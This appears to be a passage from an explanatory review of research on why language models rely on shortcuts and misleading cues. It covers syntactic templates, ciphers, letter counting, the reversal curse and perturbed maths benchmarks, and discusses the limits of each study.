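GPT-4 handled the word-order cases that BERT had failed, but still made mistakes on the subsequence and constituent tests. Llama 2 answered "entailment" almost every time on both tests. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its constituent score to 94% but lowered its subsequence score to 61%. These models are now several generations old, so their scores show how the problem had changed since BERT but don't indicate how current models would do.

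In the negation test, Yuan and colleagues added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. The phrase is always true, so the right label stayed the same, yet GPT-4's accuracy fell by 31 percentage points. The strange ending may itself have been confusing, since accuracy also fell, to 67%, when they repeated phrases without a negation, such as "and red is red". But GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often in the negation test, as expected if it was treating negation as a cue for that label.

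### Planting a grammatical cue

Researchers can also add a cue to the training data themselves, so that they can control its strength and reverse it later. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, inserted the word "honestly" into restaurant and business reviews. In the strongest version, the word appeared in no one-star reviews, in every five-star review, and increasingly often in the ratings between. After training on these reviews, BERT predicted the exact rating of 63% of new reviews with the same pattern. Its accuracy fell to 36% when the pattern was reversed.

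The "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example comes from Shaib and colleagues, who used this method to study grammar. They define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions about geography often have this template and questions about food rarely do, the template might determine what kind of answer a model gives.

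The training set contained 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts about 10,225 subjects. Each fact linked two names or terms, such as a place and its country, or a film and its director. The facts came from four domains (places, people, organizations and creative works), each with its own templates. The templates were deliberately worded neutrally to avoid words like "located" that would reveal the domain.

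They then trained the openly available OLMo 2 language models on these examples. The models had to complete a sentence with the second name. To test them, Shaib and colleagues worded each sentence in five ways, using a template from either the fact's own domain or another. The table shows one set of wordings and the average accuracies of the model with 7 billion parameters.

| Prompt variant | Example for a place X and country Y | Own domain | Other domain |
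|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording from training | X "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" Y | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonyms | X "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" Y | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonyms | X "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" Y | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Disfluent (random words, same grammar) | X "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" Y | 0.22 | 0.27 |
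| Paraphrase (different grammar) | "a fundamental association exists between" X and Y | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Accuracy on the exact training wording fell from 0.92 to 0.51 when the template came from another domain. The names and the expected answer stayed the same, so the change of template must have caused the drop. Some of the wrong answers fitted the other domain. For example, when the template had appeared with facts about what kind of thing something is, the model completed a sentence about Catalonia with "province" instead of "Spain". The smaller and larger models, with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, showed similar drops on the exact wording.

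The disfluent prompts kept the grammatical template but replaced the words with nonsense. Accuracy on them was only 0.22, and the other two models also did badly. The template had a strong influence in fluent sentences but usually not in nonsense ones like the Paris question, so it was not enough on its own to reliably trigger the right answer.

The model may have relied partly on small words such as "is", "to" and "a" rather than on grammar alone. In the examples above, the synonym and antonym versions keep these words along with the grammar, while the disfluent version changes most of them.

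The neutral wording is also ambiguous, because a sentence saying that Catalonia is associated with something could end in "Spain" or "Barcelona". In the training data, the template was almost the only indication of which fact to give. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to use grammar as a cue, but not that it would prefer grammar if the words made the question clear.

### Do released models use the same cue?

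A simpler explanation for the answer "France" is that the model has memorized the pair of names, which occur together so often that "Paris" might be enough to produce "France" in almost any sentence. Shaib and colleagues distinguish the two explanations by the scores each predicts. A model that had memorized the pairs should do well with every wording, including templates from other domains, while one that relied on the template should do well with synonyms, antonyms and even nonsense in the original domain, and much worse outside it.

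Accuracy dropped when only the template changed, so memorized pairs alone cannot explain the OLMo results. But the single answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is consistent with either memorized pairs or reliance on the template.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the template effect in released models that they had not trained. They used prompts from FlanV2, a collection of training data that combines existing tasks with fixed wordings. Because they could not know exactly which wordings a model had seen with which examples, they counted a template as belonging to the model's domain if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and to another domain otherwise.

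In a task about the sentiment of short online posts, replacing words with synonyms produced the predicted gap between in-domain and out-of-domain scores for three models. OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 out-of-domain, GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and GPT-4o mini scored 1.00 and 0.44. Llama 4 Maverick showed no gap, scoring 0.33 in both.

Other results fit the explanation of a grammatical shortcut less well. OLMo 2 scored only 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with nonsense in its own domain, although reliance on the template should have made both scores high. In an inference task, Llama 4 Maverick scored about the same inside and outside its domain with every wording, which Shaib and colleagues interpret as memorization. GPT-4o did much better with nonsense wording (0.89) than with synonyms (0.44) in its own domain, which a grammatical shortcut doesn't explain.

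The sorting method may also exaggerate the gap. Whatever feature a model relies on, its answers to a prompt and a close rewording will probably be both right or both wrong. Some difference between the two groups would therefore appear even if grammar had no effect.

Only OLMo was definitely trained on these two tasks, and Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models. They found that unfamiliar combinations of grammar and topic can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

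### Finding cues automatically

Most of these tests begin with a researcher's guess about the cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for cues and the test of whether a model uses them. Its system works in four steps, illustrated here with negation.

1. **Propose cues.** A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests patterns that shouldn't determine the answer, such as a negation in the hypothesis. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example. The system checks and repairs the code, and merges patterns that are nearly the same.
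2. **Test the correlation.** The code runs on the labeled data, and a statistical test checks whether the pattern occurs unusually often with one label. The correlation has to appear again in a separate part of the data. This guards against chance findings, which are likely when a system tests many patterns.
3. **Look for signs that the model uses the cue.** The system selects examples where the cue points to the wrong label, such as sentence pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions. It then checks whether the model still predicts "contradiction" more often than when there is no negation.
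4. **Edit the cue.** One language model rewrites the examples to remove the negation without changing the right label. The code confirms that the negation is gone, and a different language model checks that the relationship between the sentences is the same. The cue passes if removing it lowers the predicted probability of "contradiction" by a large enough and statistically reliable amount.

In MultiNLI, the system kept ten patterns after the second step, including the familiar ones of word overlap, negation and sentence length. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis had about ten times the usual odds of being contradictions, but neither model relied on that pattern.

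Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the system on movie reviews, where they expected it to find no shortcuts. Many words correlated with positive or negative labels, but removing them while preserving the review's sentiment had almost no effect on BERT's predictions, so the predictions depended on more than those particular words. This check is useful because a method that flagged every predictive word would mistake core features for shortcuts.

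In a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not, the system found ten patterns, six of which involved words for demographic groups. Both models showed reliance on all ten when tested with edits that could remove several patterns from a comment at once. Under a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, BERT no longer showed reliance on one of the ten.

This approach finds only cues that a short program can detect, so it would miss subtle differences in topic or tone, for example. The editing experiments also used only BERT and RoBERTa, which are much smaller and older than current chatbots.

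### Alcohol, smoking and drug use in clinical notes

In medical records, this kind of error can affect how doctors treat a patient. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models classify the social history sections of hospital notes as documenting current drug use, past drug use, or neither. The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of notes without documented drug use for which the model reported it.

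Llama 3.1 70B had a false positive rate for drug use of 66% when the note documented drinking and 29% when it did not. For smoking, the rates were 61% and 30%. The task was to report what the note said about drugs, even if people who drink or smoke are more likely to use them. The core feature was therefore the statement about drug use, or its absence, while drinking and smoking were cues.

Notes about people who drink may differ in other ways, such as by being longer or mentioning more health problems, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the mention of alcohol caused the errors. Sakib and colleagues therefore deleted the mentions of alcohol and tested the model again. The false positive rate fell from 66% to 55%. The mentions had an effect, but removing them closed less than a third of the 37-point gap between the two groups of notes. Some of the patients also smoked, so other cues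 may have remained after the deletion.

Asking the model to explain its reasoning step by step lowered the false positive rate to 34% for notes that documented drinking and to 7% for the others. Warning it not to infer one behavior from another lowered the rate for notes that documented drinking to 41%. Both changes made the model more accurate, but a large gap remained between the two groups of notes. A smaller Llama model that Sakib and colleagues trained on similar notes also had a higher false positive rate when the note documented drinking, at 32% compared with 12%.

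The effect varied by model. When Qwen, a model with 72 billion parameters, received three examples in its prompt, its false positive rate was 53% whether or not the note documented smoking, so smoking did not seem to cause its errors. Llama's error rate also differed by the patient's sex. Among notes that documented drinking, it wrongly reported drug use for 71% of men and 54% of women.

People may make these errors too. Sakib and colleagues point out that the errors resemble biases that other researchers have documented among health care providers. Sakib's team didn't give the notes to doctors, so the study doesn't show whether people would have made the same mistakes at a similar rate.

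### When an edit changes too much

A counterfactual edit should change only one thing, but this is difficult with language. Removing a word can make a sentence ambiguous, and adding an irrelevant one can make it strange. A small change to a familiar mathematics problem or riddle may also make it harder. Sometimes an edit fails to make the intended change. In Shaib and colleagues' antonym example, lacking a "superficial detachment" still sounds more like being connected than being separate, so a high score on that prompt is weak evidence that the model ignored its meaning.

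Independent checks can catch some of these problems. Srikanth and Rudinger had a second person label the edited examples without seeing the intended answers. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of the edits their system had accepted and found 94 had kept the right label. That accuracy is good enough to detect a large average effect, but a bad edit could still explain a single changed answer.

Even with a perfect edit, a drop in accuracy doesn't show which cue the model relied on. The model might have lost useful information, or the extra text might have distracted it. Its specific wrong answers can help identify the cue, as in the experiments where models chose "entailment" for overlapping words or "province" for an unfamiliar template. Researchers can also make a similar edit that leaves the cue unchanged, or test a system that has no access to the cue.

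Xu and Gao used both kinds of control in their study of failure logs. They trained two smaller models as judges on the labels in the logs, and these judges scored nearly 100%. When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps after the error with plausible new reasoning, the judges' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. The same text lowered the accuracy of a simple classifier by 9 points, even though the classifier processed each step separately and had no information about where the reasoning stopped. The added text was therefore somewhat confusing in itself, but that could explain only a small part of the judges' losses. In a separate control, Xu and Gao added a generic sentence to the steps before the error, which did not change where the reasoning ended. The judges they tested this way lost no accuracy.

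Each trained judge moved its wrong answer to the new last step with reasoning in at most 8% of cases, so the judges had not simply learned to choose that step. Most of the new answers were between the error and the end of the log. The judges clearly depended on where the reasoning stopped, but they had learned a more complicated rule than the one Xu and Gao had used to find the cue.

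## Why do language models stumble on counting, spelling and simple ciphers?

In the experiments on wording, the cue was in the question, but the likelihood of the answer can also act as a cue. A language model learns which text is common, and common text is often right, so the model may favor it even in tasks where likelihood is unrelated to correctness. Many errors on ciphers, and some on counting, fit this explanation.

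Two other causes produce similar-looking errors without any misleading statistics. Models read tokens rather than letters, which makes letters hard to count. They also learn facts in the order the training text states them, and may be unable to give them in reverse.

### The pull toward likely text

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Decoding works the same way whatever the message says. But in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) predicted that language models would decode ordinary sentences better than strange ones, because the models are trained mainly to predict likely text.

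The argument uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Here the input is the coded message and the output is a possible decoding. P(input | output) is the probability of the coded message if that decoding were the real message. P(output) is the probability of the decoding as a piece of text, regardless of the coded message. Only one decoding fits a given coded message and shift, so P(input | output) should be zero for every wrong answer, and P(output) should not matter. But a neural network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, so a wrong answer can have the highest probability if it is common enough as text.

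In one of the tests, the correct answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". In rot-13, "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq", so the coded words differ by one letter. Suppose a model sees "punagrq" and reads the letters fairly well, but considers "changed" 1,000 times as probable as "chanted" in this sentence. With these invented numbers, the calculation is:

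| Candidate | P(input given output) | Relative P(output) | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chanted (right) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 8% |
| changed (wrong) | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 92% |

The letters favor the right word, "chanted", by 90 to 1, but the sentence favors "changed" by 1,000 to 1. If the sentence favored "changed" by only 10 to 1, the model would give "chanted" a probability of 90%. In tests of this kind, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

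The coded letters are the core feature here, and the ordinariness of the sentence is the cue. The cue helps with most real messages, which are ordinary sentences, and could help a model correct a typing error. It misleads the model when the message is unusual.

### How GPT-4 and its contemporaries did

McCoy and colleagues gave 11 tasks to five models: Claude 3, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3, GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5. The tasks included ciphers, counting, sorting and reversing lists of words. Most of the tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well for any input. To vary how likely the answer was, the researchers started with sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with improbable ones to get "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then shuffled the words to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

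The table gives some results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. They are now history, and current models may do much better.

| Task | What varied | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | The answer | 83% | 2% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | The input | 21% | 11% |
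| Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game | The version of the game | 42% | 23% |

The likelihood of the answer clearly affected performance in nearly every combination of model and task. The likelihood of the input mattered much less, except when models had to give the birthdays of public figures. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so a model must have learned it from text about that person.

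The models also did better on more common tasks. People use rot-13 online to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, and it is over 100 times as common in internet text as rot-12, which is no more complicated. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common shifts, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. Similarly, it did reasonably well at calculating (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poorly at (7/5)x + 31. Claude 3 could decode some of the rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, but it too did especially well on rot-13.

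GPT-4's wrong answers on rare shifts were often famous quotations. Given a coded sentence about a university professor, it replied with "To be or not to be, that is the question" and the lines that follow. The formula explains these errors. If a model can hardly read the code, P(input | output) is about the same for every possible answer, so the choice depends on P(output), which is high for famous quotations.

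The same effect appears in counting. When the models counted the words in lists of up to 100, their accuracy often jumped at multiples of 10. GPT-4 did better on lists of 30 words than on lists of 29, and 30 is much more common in text than 29. Its accuracy correlated more strongly with the frequency of the number (a rank correlation of 0.84) than with the length of the list (0.70).

Suppose a model can't tell whether a list has 29 or 30 items. If it always answers 30, the more common number, it will be right about every list of 30 and wrong about every list of 29. A high score on lists of 30 therefore doesn't mean that the model counts them better than lists of 29.

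McCoy and colleagues claim that unlikely answers and rare tasks are harder for language models, not that models can't handle them. To show that a task was impossible, they would have had to show that even the best available methods failed. Most of their prompts only described the task. A better prompt might raise every score, but both scores in each comparison came from the same prompt, so the difference still needs an explanation. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step substantially improved its decoding of ciphers, but likelihood still affected the results.

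### Later tests

The follow-up paper *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao et al., 2024) tested a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on some of the tasks. The model did much better than the earlier ones, but its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely ones. It also tended to write more reasoning before giving an unlikely answer.

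In the original tests, o1 scored about equally on common and rare tasks, partly because many scores were close to 100%. The gap between them returned on harder tests. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It was almost perfect at making acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. These results are also dated, since o1-preview was released in September 2024.

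The prompting method in *Strategy-Induct* (2026) improved cipher decoding most for the less common shifts, possibly because its prompts explain how to continue from the end of the alphabet back to the beginning. The improvement supports the claim that the rare shifts were harder rather than impossible.

In a more direct test with no message to decode, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. The letters contained no evidence for any of the 26 options, so an unbiased model would give each a probability of about 4%. Three small open models all had clear preferences. The two Gemma models favored a few small shifts, one of them very strongly. This may be because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3, or because small numbers are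 common in text generally.

The evidence on current frontier models is better for counting. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of a's separated by commas. They measured the length up to which each model was right more than half the time. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 was right almost every time up to 317 items, but its accuracy fell quickly beyond that.

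Many of the wrong answers beyond these limits were round numbers. In an earlier version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan found that multiples of 10 and 100 were especially frequent and that 500 was the most common guess. This resembles GPT-4's preference for 30 over 29. But a round number can also be a sensible way to give a rough estimate, as when somebody guesses the size of a crowd.

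Other errors don't fit the likelihood explanation. In one counting test, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers beyond its limit were exactly 100 too low. A preference for common numbers would not preserve the last two digits of the correct answer, so the model had apparently kept part of the count and lost a hundred. The choice of separator also mattered. One frontier model could count a's up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did.

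Dai and Fan suggest that identical items are hard to count because nothing distinguishes one position from another. A running count such as "20 so far" is of little use if the model can't identify the twentieth item. Across 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, turning it on used a median of 224 times as many tokens but left the median counting limit unchanged. Keeping track therefore seems to be a difficulty in long counts, separate from any pull toward common numbers.

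### Do people favor likely answers too?

People also find probable sentences easier to process, and in at least some cases they do better on familiar tasks than on similar new ones. McCoy and colleagues mention both findings but didn't give their own tests to people. They suspect that people would be less sensitive to likelihood than language models are, because people can apply a procedure to a new case. Somebody who decodes rot-13 by counting along the alphabet could decode rot-12 the same way, though somebody who had memorized the letter pairs for rot-13 might be slower at rot-12.

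People also differ from language models in how they count. According to research summarized in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024), children first learn the numbers from 1 to 5 separately, then work out how counting applies to all numbers. People lose count of long rows, but with a pencil they can cross off each item and continue for as long as their patience lasts. An adult with unlimited time and paper would rarely fail suddenly after a few dozen or a few hundred items.

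### Letters hidden inside tokens

For years, a popular way to make a chatbot fail was to ask how many r's are in "strawberry". Even the largest models often answered two instead of three. The usual explanation is the way models process text. Rarity is not an obvious explanation, because the word and the number three are both common.

Before a model receives any text, a program called a tokenizer divides it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Most modern tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, chooses the pieces according to how often they occur. A frequent word may be a single token, while a rare one may need several. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into three:

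| Token | Letters a person sees | Number of r's |
|---|---|---|
| str | s, t, r | 1 |
| aw | a, w | 0 |
| berry | b, e, r, r, y | 2 |

The model receives a number for each token, and the token's spelling can't be worked out from that number. To count the r's in "strawberry" correctly, the model must have learned that "str" contains one r and "berry" contains two, and it must then add those counts.

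The division of text into tokens also depends on capital letters, spaces and punctuation. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, found 11 versions of "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary. The model has to learn the spelling of each one separately.

Although the input doesn't show individual letters, models do learn many of these spellings, because training text contains plenty of spelled-out words, rhymes and typing errors. McCoy and colleagues tested their five models and found that they could reliably spell their tokens.

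Rabe and colleagues tested how much the missing letters matter by training pairs of small models on the same data in the same order. One model in each pair received ordinary tokens, and the other also received information about the characters in each token. In the largest pair, the character information raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither model could spell any test word backward. The missing letters were clearly part of the problem, but the better model still got most of the answers wrong because it also had to learn how to use the letters.

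### Is it the tokens or the unfamiliar words?

The likelihood explanation suggests that models should find random strings such as "xqfb" harder than English words, because random strings are less likely to appear in text. The token explanation suggests the opposite, because tokenizers have few long pieces that fit random strings and so split them into shorter pieces, which hide less of the spelling.

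*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) compared how accurately eight open models, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, handled English words and random strings. The random strings were matched in length to the English words, except in one task with long documents, but their tokens averaged 1.9 letters rather than 3.2. Most comparisons showed no clear difference in accuracy. In 23 of the 25 that did, the models were more accurate with random strings, which favors the token explanation.

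The models also made more mistakes when a word had more tokens. When they counted the letters in an English word without reasoning first, they were correct for 97.7% of one-token words but only 46.2% of words with six or more tokens. With reasoning turned on, accuracy was higher but still fell between these two groups, from 100% to 75%. Part of the decline may be because words with more tokens usually have more letters.

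One of the models, Gemma 4 31B, gave 11 as the number of letters in "undeclared". The word has 10, split into the tokens "unde", "cl" and "ared", which have 4, 2 and 4 letters. The very good results for one-token words suggest that a long token is not a problem in itself. A model can learn that "terminal" has eight letters as a fact about that token. It seems to have more trouble when it must combine several tokens whose lengths are hidden.

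Other evidence suggests that tokens matter less. In *CharBench* (2025), models averaged 50.3% on a set of character tasks, and their accuracy at counting a letter depended more on how many times it occurred than on how the tokenizer had split the word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that many small open models were close to guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave the same answer, typically "1", whatever the word. This suggests that a model falls back on a common answer when it fails to count, so tokens and likelihood can both contribute to the same error.

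### Can current models count letters?

Many models now handle simple letter questions well. Larni and colleagues tested models on counting the characters in a string, with four examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 70% for a Qwen 3.5 model with 2 billion parameters to 96% for one with 27 billion. But when models had to copy the text between two numbered character positions in a long document, the best score was 6.75%. The study didn't include closed frontier models, so its results don't show how well the strongest systems do.

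The strawberry question has become a poor test because so many people have asked and discussed it. Rabe and colleagues found that many models had improved on it, but small variations of the question could still make recent models fail.

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video of ChatGPT's voice mode that spread online in September 2026. The chatbot said that "seventeen" has three e's instead of four, and it repeated that count even after spelling the word correctly. It had also said that it was running GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, so the video is poor evidence about GPT-6. Hidden letters are also unlikely to be the only cause of the error, since the chatbot had just named them all.

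People miscount letters too, especially in long words. Gemma counted 14 letters instead of 13 in "verisimilarly", and a person in a hurry could easily make the same mistake. But models did worse than people on spelling tasks in a comparison by Shin and Kaneko, which Rabe and colleagues cite. Few literate adults would repeat a wrong letter count for a short word after spelling it aloud and hearing that the count was wrong.

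### Facts learned in one direction

A model trained on the sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" may complete "Alice's husband is" with "Bob" but fail to complete "Bob's wife is" with "Alice". Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in a paper first released in 2023. Training on the original sentence makes "Bob" more probable after "Alice's husband is", but doesn't directly train the model to produce "Alice" after "Bob", so the failure can be explained without reference to tokens or a misleading cue.

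The question has to reverse the relationship as well as the names. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping only the names does not always produce a statement that follows from the original. For example, "Bob's husband is Alice" would be a bad test because it does not follow from "Alice's husband is Bob".

Researchers can isolate the problem by training a model on facts in one direction and testing it in the other. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a model with 1 billion parameters, which almost never answered the reversed questions correctly. When the researchers added a special set of examples called an identity bridge to the training data, the model succeeded about half the time. The failure is therefore not inevitable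 when a model predicts one token after another.

Another remedy is to change the training task, for example by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and having the model fill them in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that such methods can help only if training explicitly requires the model to predict the name that the reversed question asks for. Measurements inside the models suggested that they had stored the two directions separately. A model that answers both questions may therefore have learned two associations instead of one fact that it can use either way.

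Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same problem in 13 released models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the answer. They then asked about the fact without the passage. The answer to a direct question was the name that came later in the text, and the answer to a reverse question was the name that came first. For example, Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

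Without reasoning, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse questions about facts it had stored. All but one of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions. The gap is much smaller than in Ma's experiment, probably because ordinary training text states many facts in both directions. The two kinds of question also ask for different names, and some names may be harder to recall for reasons unrelated to direction.

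When the models chose from several possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the connection in both directions but couldn't always produce the name. Letting GPT-5 reason before answering reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2. They think the extra text mainly helped the model retrieve facts it had already stored, since the questions didn't require several steps of logic.

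People also recognize names they can't recall. Calderon and colleagues compare the models' behavior to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person is sure they know something but needs time or a reminder to produce it. They base the comparison on earlier psychological research and did not test people on the same questions. The resemblance is plausible for GPT-5's small gap on Wikipedia facts. It is much weaker for the model in Ma's experiment, because most adults who have learned that Alice's husband is Bob can also say who Bob's wife is.

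## What happens when a familiar problem is slightly changed?

In the tests on ciphers and counting, models did better when the task or the answer was common in text. Whole problems can be common too, so a model may solve one either because it has learned the method or because it has seen that problem before. Changing the problem slightly can help distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers mainly change familiar problems in three ways. They replace the names and numbers, which keeps the method the same but usually changes the answer, so a model that has only memorized the old answer will fail. They add an irrelevant detail to test whether the model can separate relevant from irrelevant information. The most direct test changes the situation so that the usual answer becomes wrong.

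### New names and numbers

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. It is a particular risk for GSM8K, a popular public collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. They also made versions with an irrelevant clause. The table shows the accuracy of some of the 25 models they tested, which are now outdated.

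| | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. Accuracy stayed closer to the original score when Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names than when they changed the numbers. This fits contamination, since a remembered answer is still right when the names change but not when the numbers do. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought this unlikely because two of the models they checked could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

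The differences may also be partly noise. A model that scores 44% on 100 questions could easily have scored anywhere from 34% to 54% on another 100 of the same kind, so one Mistral model's drop from 44% to 40% is, on its own, weak evidence of a real decline. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 ICLR blog post, argued that several of the paper's findings were not statistically significant.

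Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that accounts for some problems being harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change. The numbers in the new versions were also larger overall than those in the originals, and adjusting for this removed the significance in half of these cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats.

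Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a school problem will solve it every time, whatever names it uses, so any variation between versions is a sign of weak reasoning. This is a fair point about the variation, but it doesn't show that the models had memorized the original problems. A drop that isn't significant could still be real, but the evidence for a general drop across models is weak.

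### Details that don't matter

Irrelevant details had a much larger effect. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, a test containing many versions of 100 GSM8K problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added.

In one problem, Maria buys bars of soap that cost $8 each and last two months, and wants to know how much she will spend on soap in a year. She needs 12 / 2 = 6 bars, so the answer is 6 × $8 = $48. The changed version adds that Maria's neighbor buys a new shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months, which doesn't affect the answer. With one prompting method, the model wrote that Maria buys soap every 10 months, calculated 10 × $8 = $80, multiplied this by 12 and answered $960. With another method, it didn't use the 10, but it multiplied $8 by 12 and got $96.

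With a worked example in the prompt, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95% of the original problems but only 72% of the changed ones. It solved every tested version of only 6 of the 100 problems. Solving every version is a demanding standard because each problem had about 40 of them. Even a model with an independent 5% chance of failing each version would get all 40 right only about 13% of the time.

Shi and colleagues had also chosen problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, so some drop in accuracy was likely after any change of wording. But this can't explain why accuracy depended on the topic of the added sentence. Accuracy was 81% when the sentence was about something unrelated, such as a person's shoe size, and 63% when it was close to the topic of the problem. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy from 72% to 78%. When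 the model answered each problem 20 times, at least one answer was nearly always right, so the model could usually solve the problem but didn't do so reliably.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later found the same weakness in artificial problems with precisely controlled distractions. The distractions affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic.

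The irrelevant clauses in GSM-Symbolic were easier to mistake for relevant information than the one about a neighbor's shampoo. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, which makes 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The irrelevant clause is that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted these five and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models had seen many similar problems in which such a remark required subtraction, which would make the remark a cue for an operation.

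*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a forum post about tests run in March 2026, argues for a more charitable explanation, that the models treated every detail as if it had been included for a reason. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones. Across all 945 usable problems, accuracy fell about as much for GPT-4o and two newer Claude models as in the 2024 paper.

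But many of the added clauses were not clearly irrelevant. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets were later "confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the number of points. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as irrelevant. On questions with those clauses, accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

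The replication used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The model had not improved, yet its large drop almost disappeared, so the choice of clauses must have made the difference. But the filter may have removed tempting clauses along with ambiguous ones. Claude Opus 4.6, the other judge, would have kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, although the drops were not significant in that larger set either. With only 117 problems, a small effect could also go undetected.

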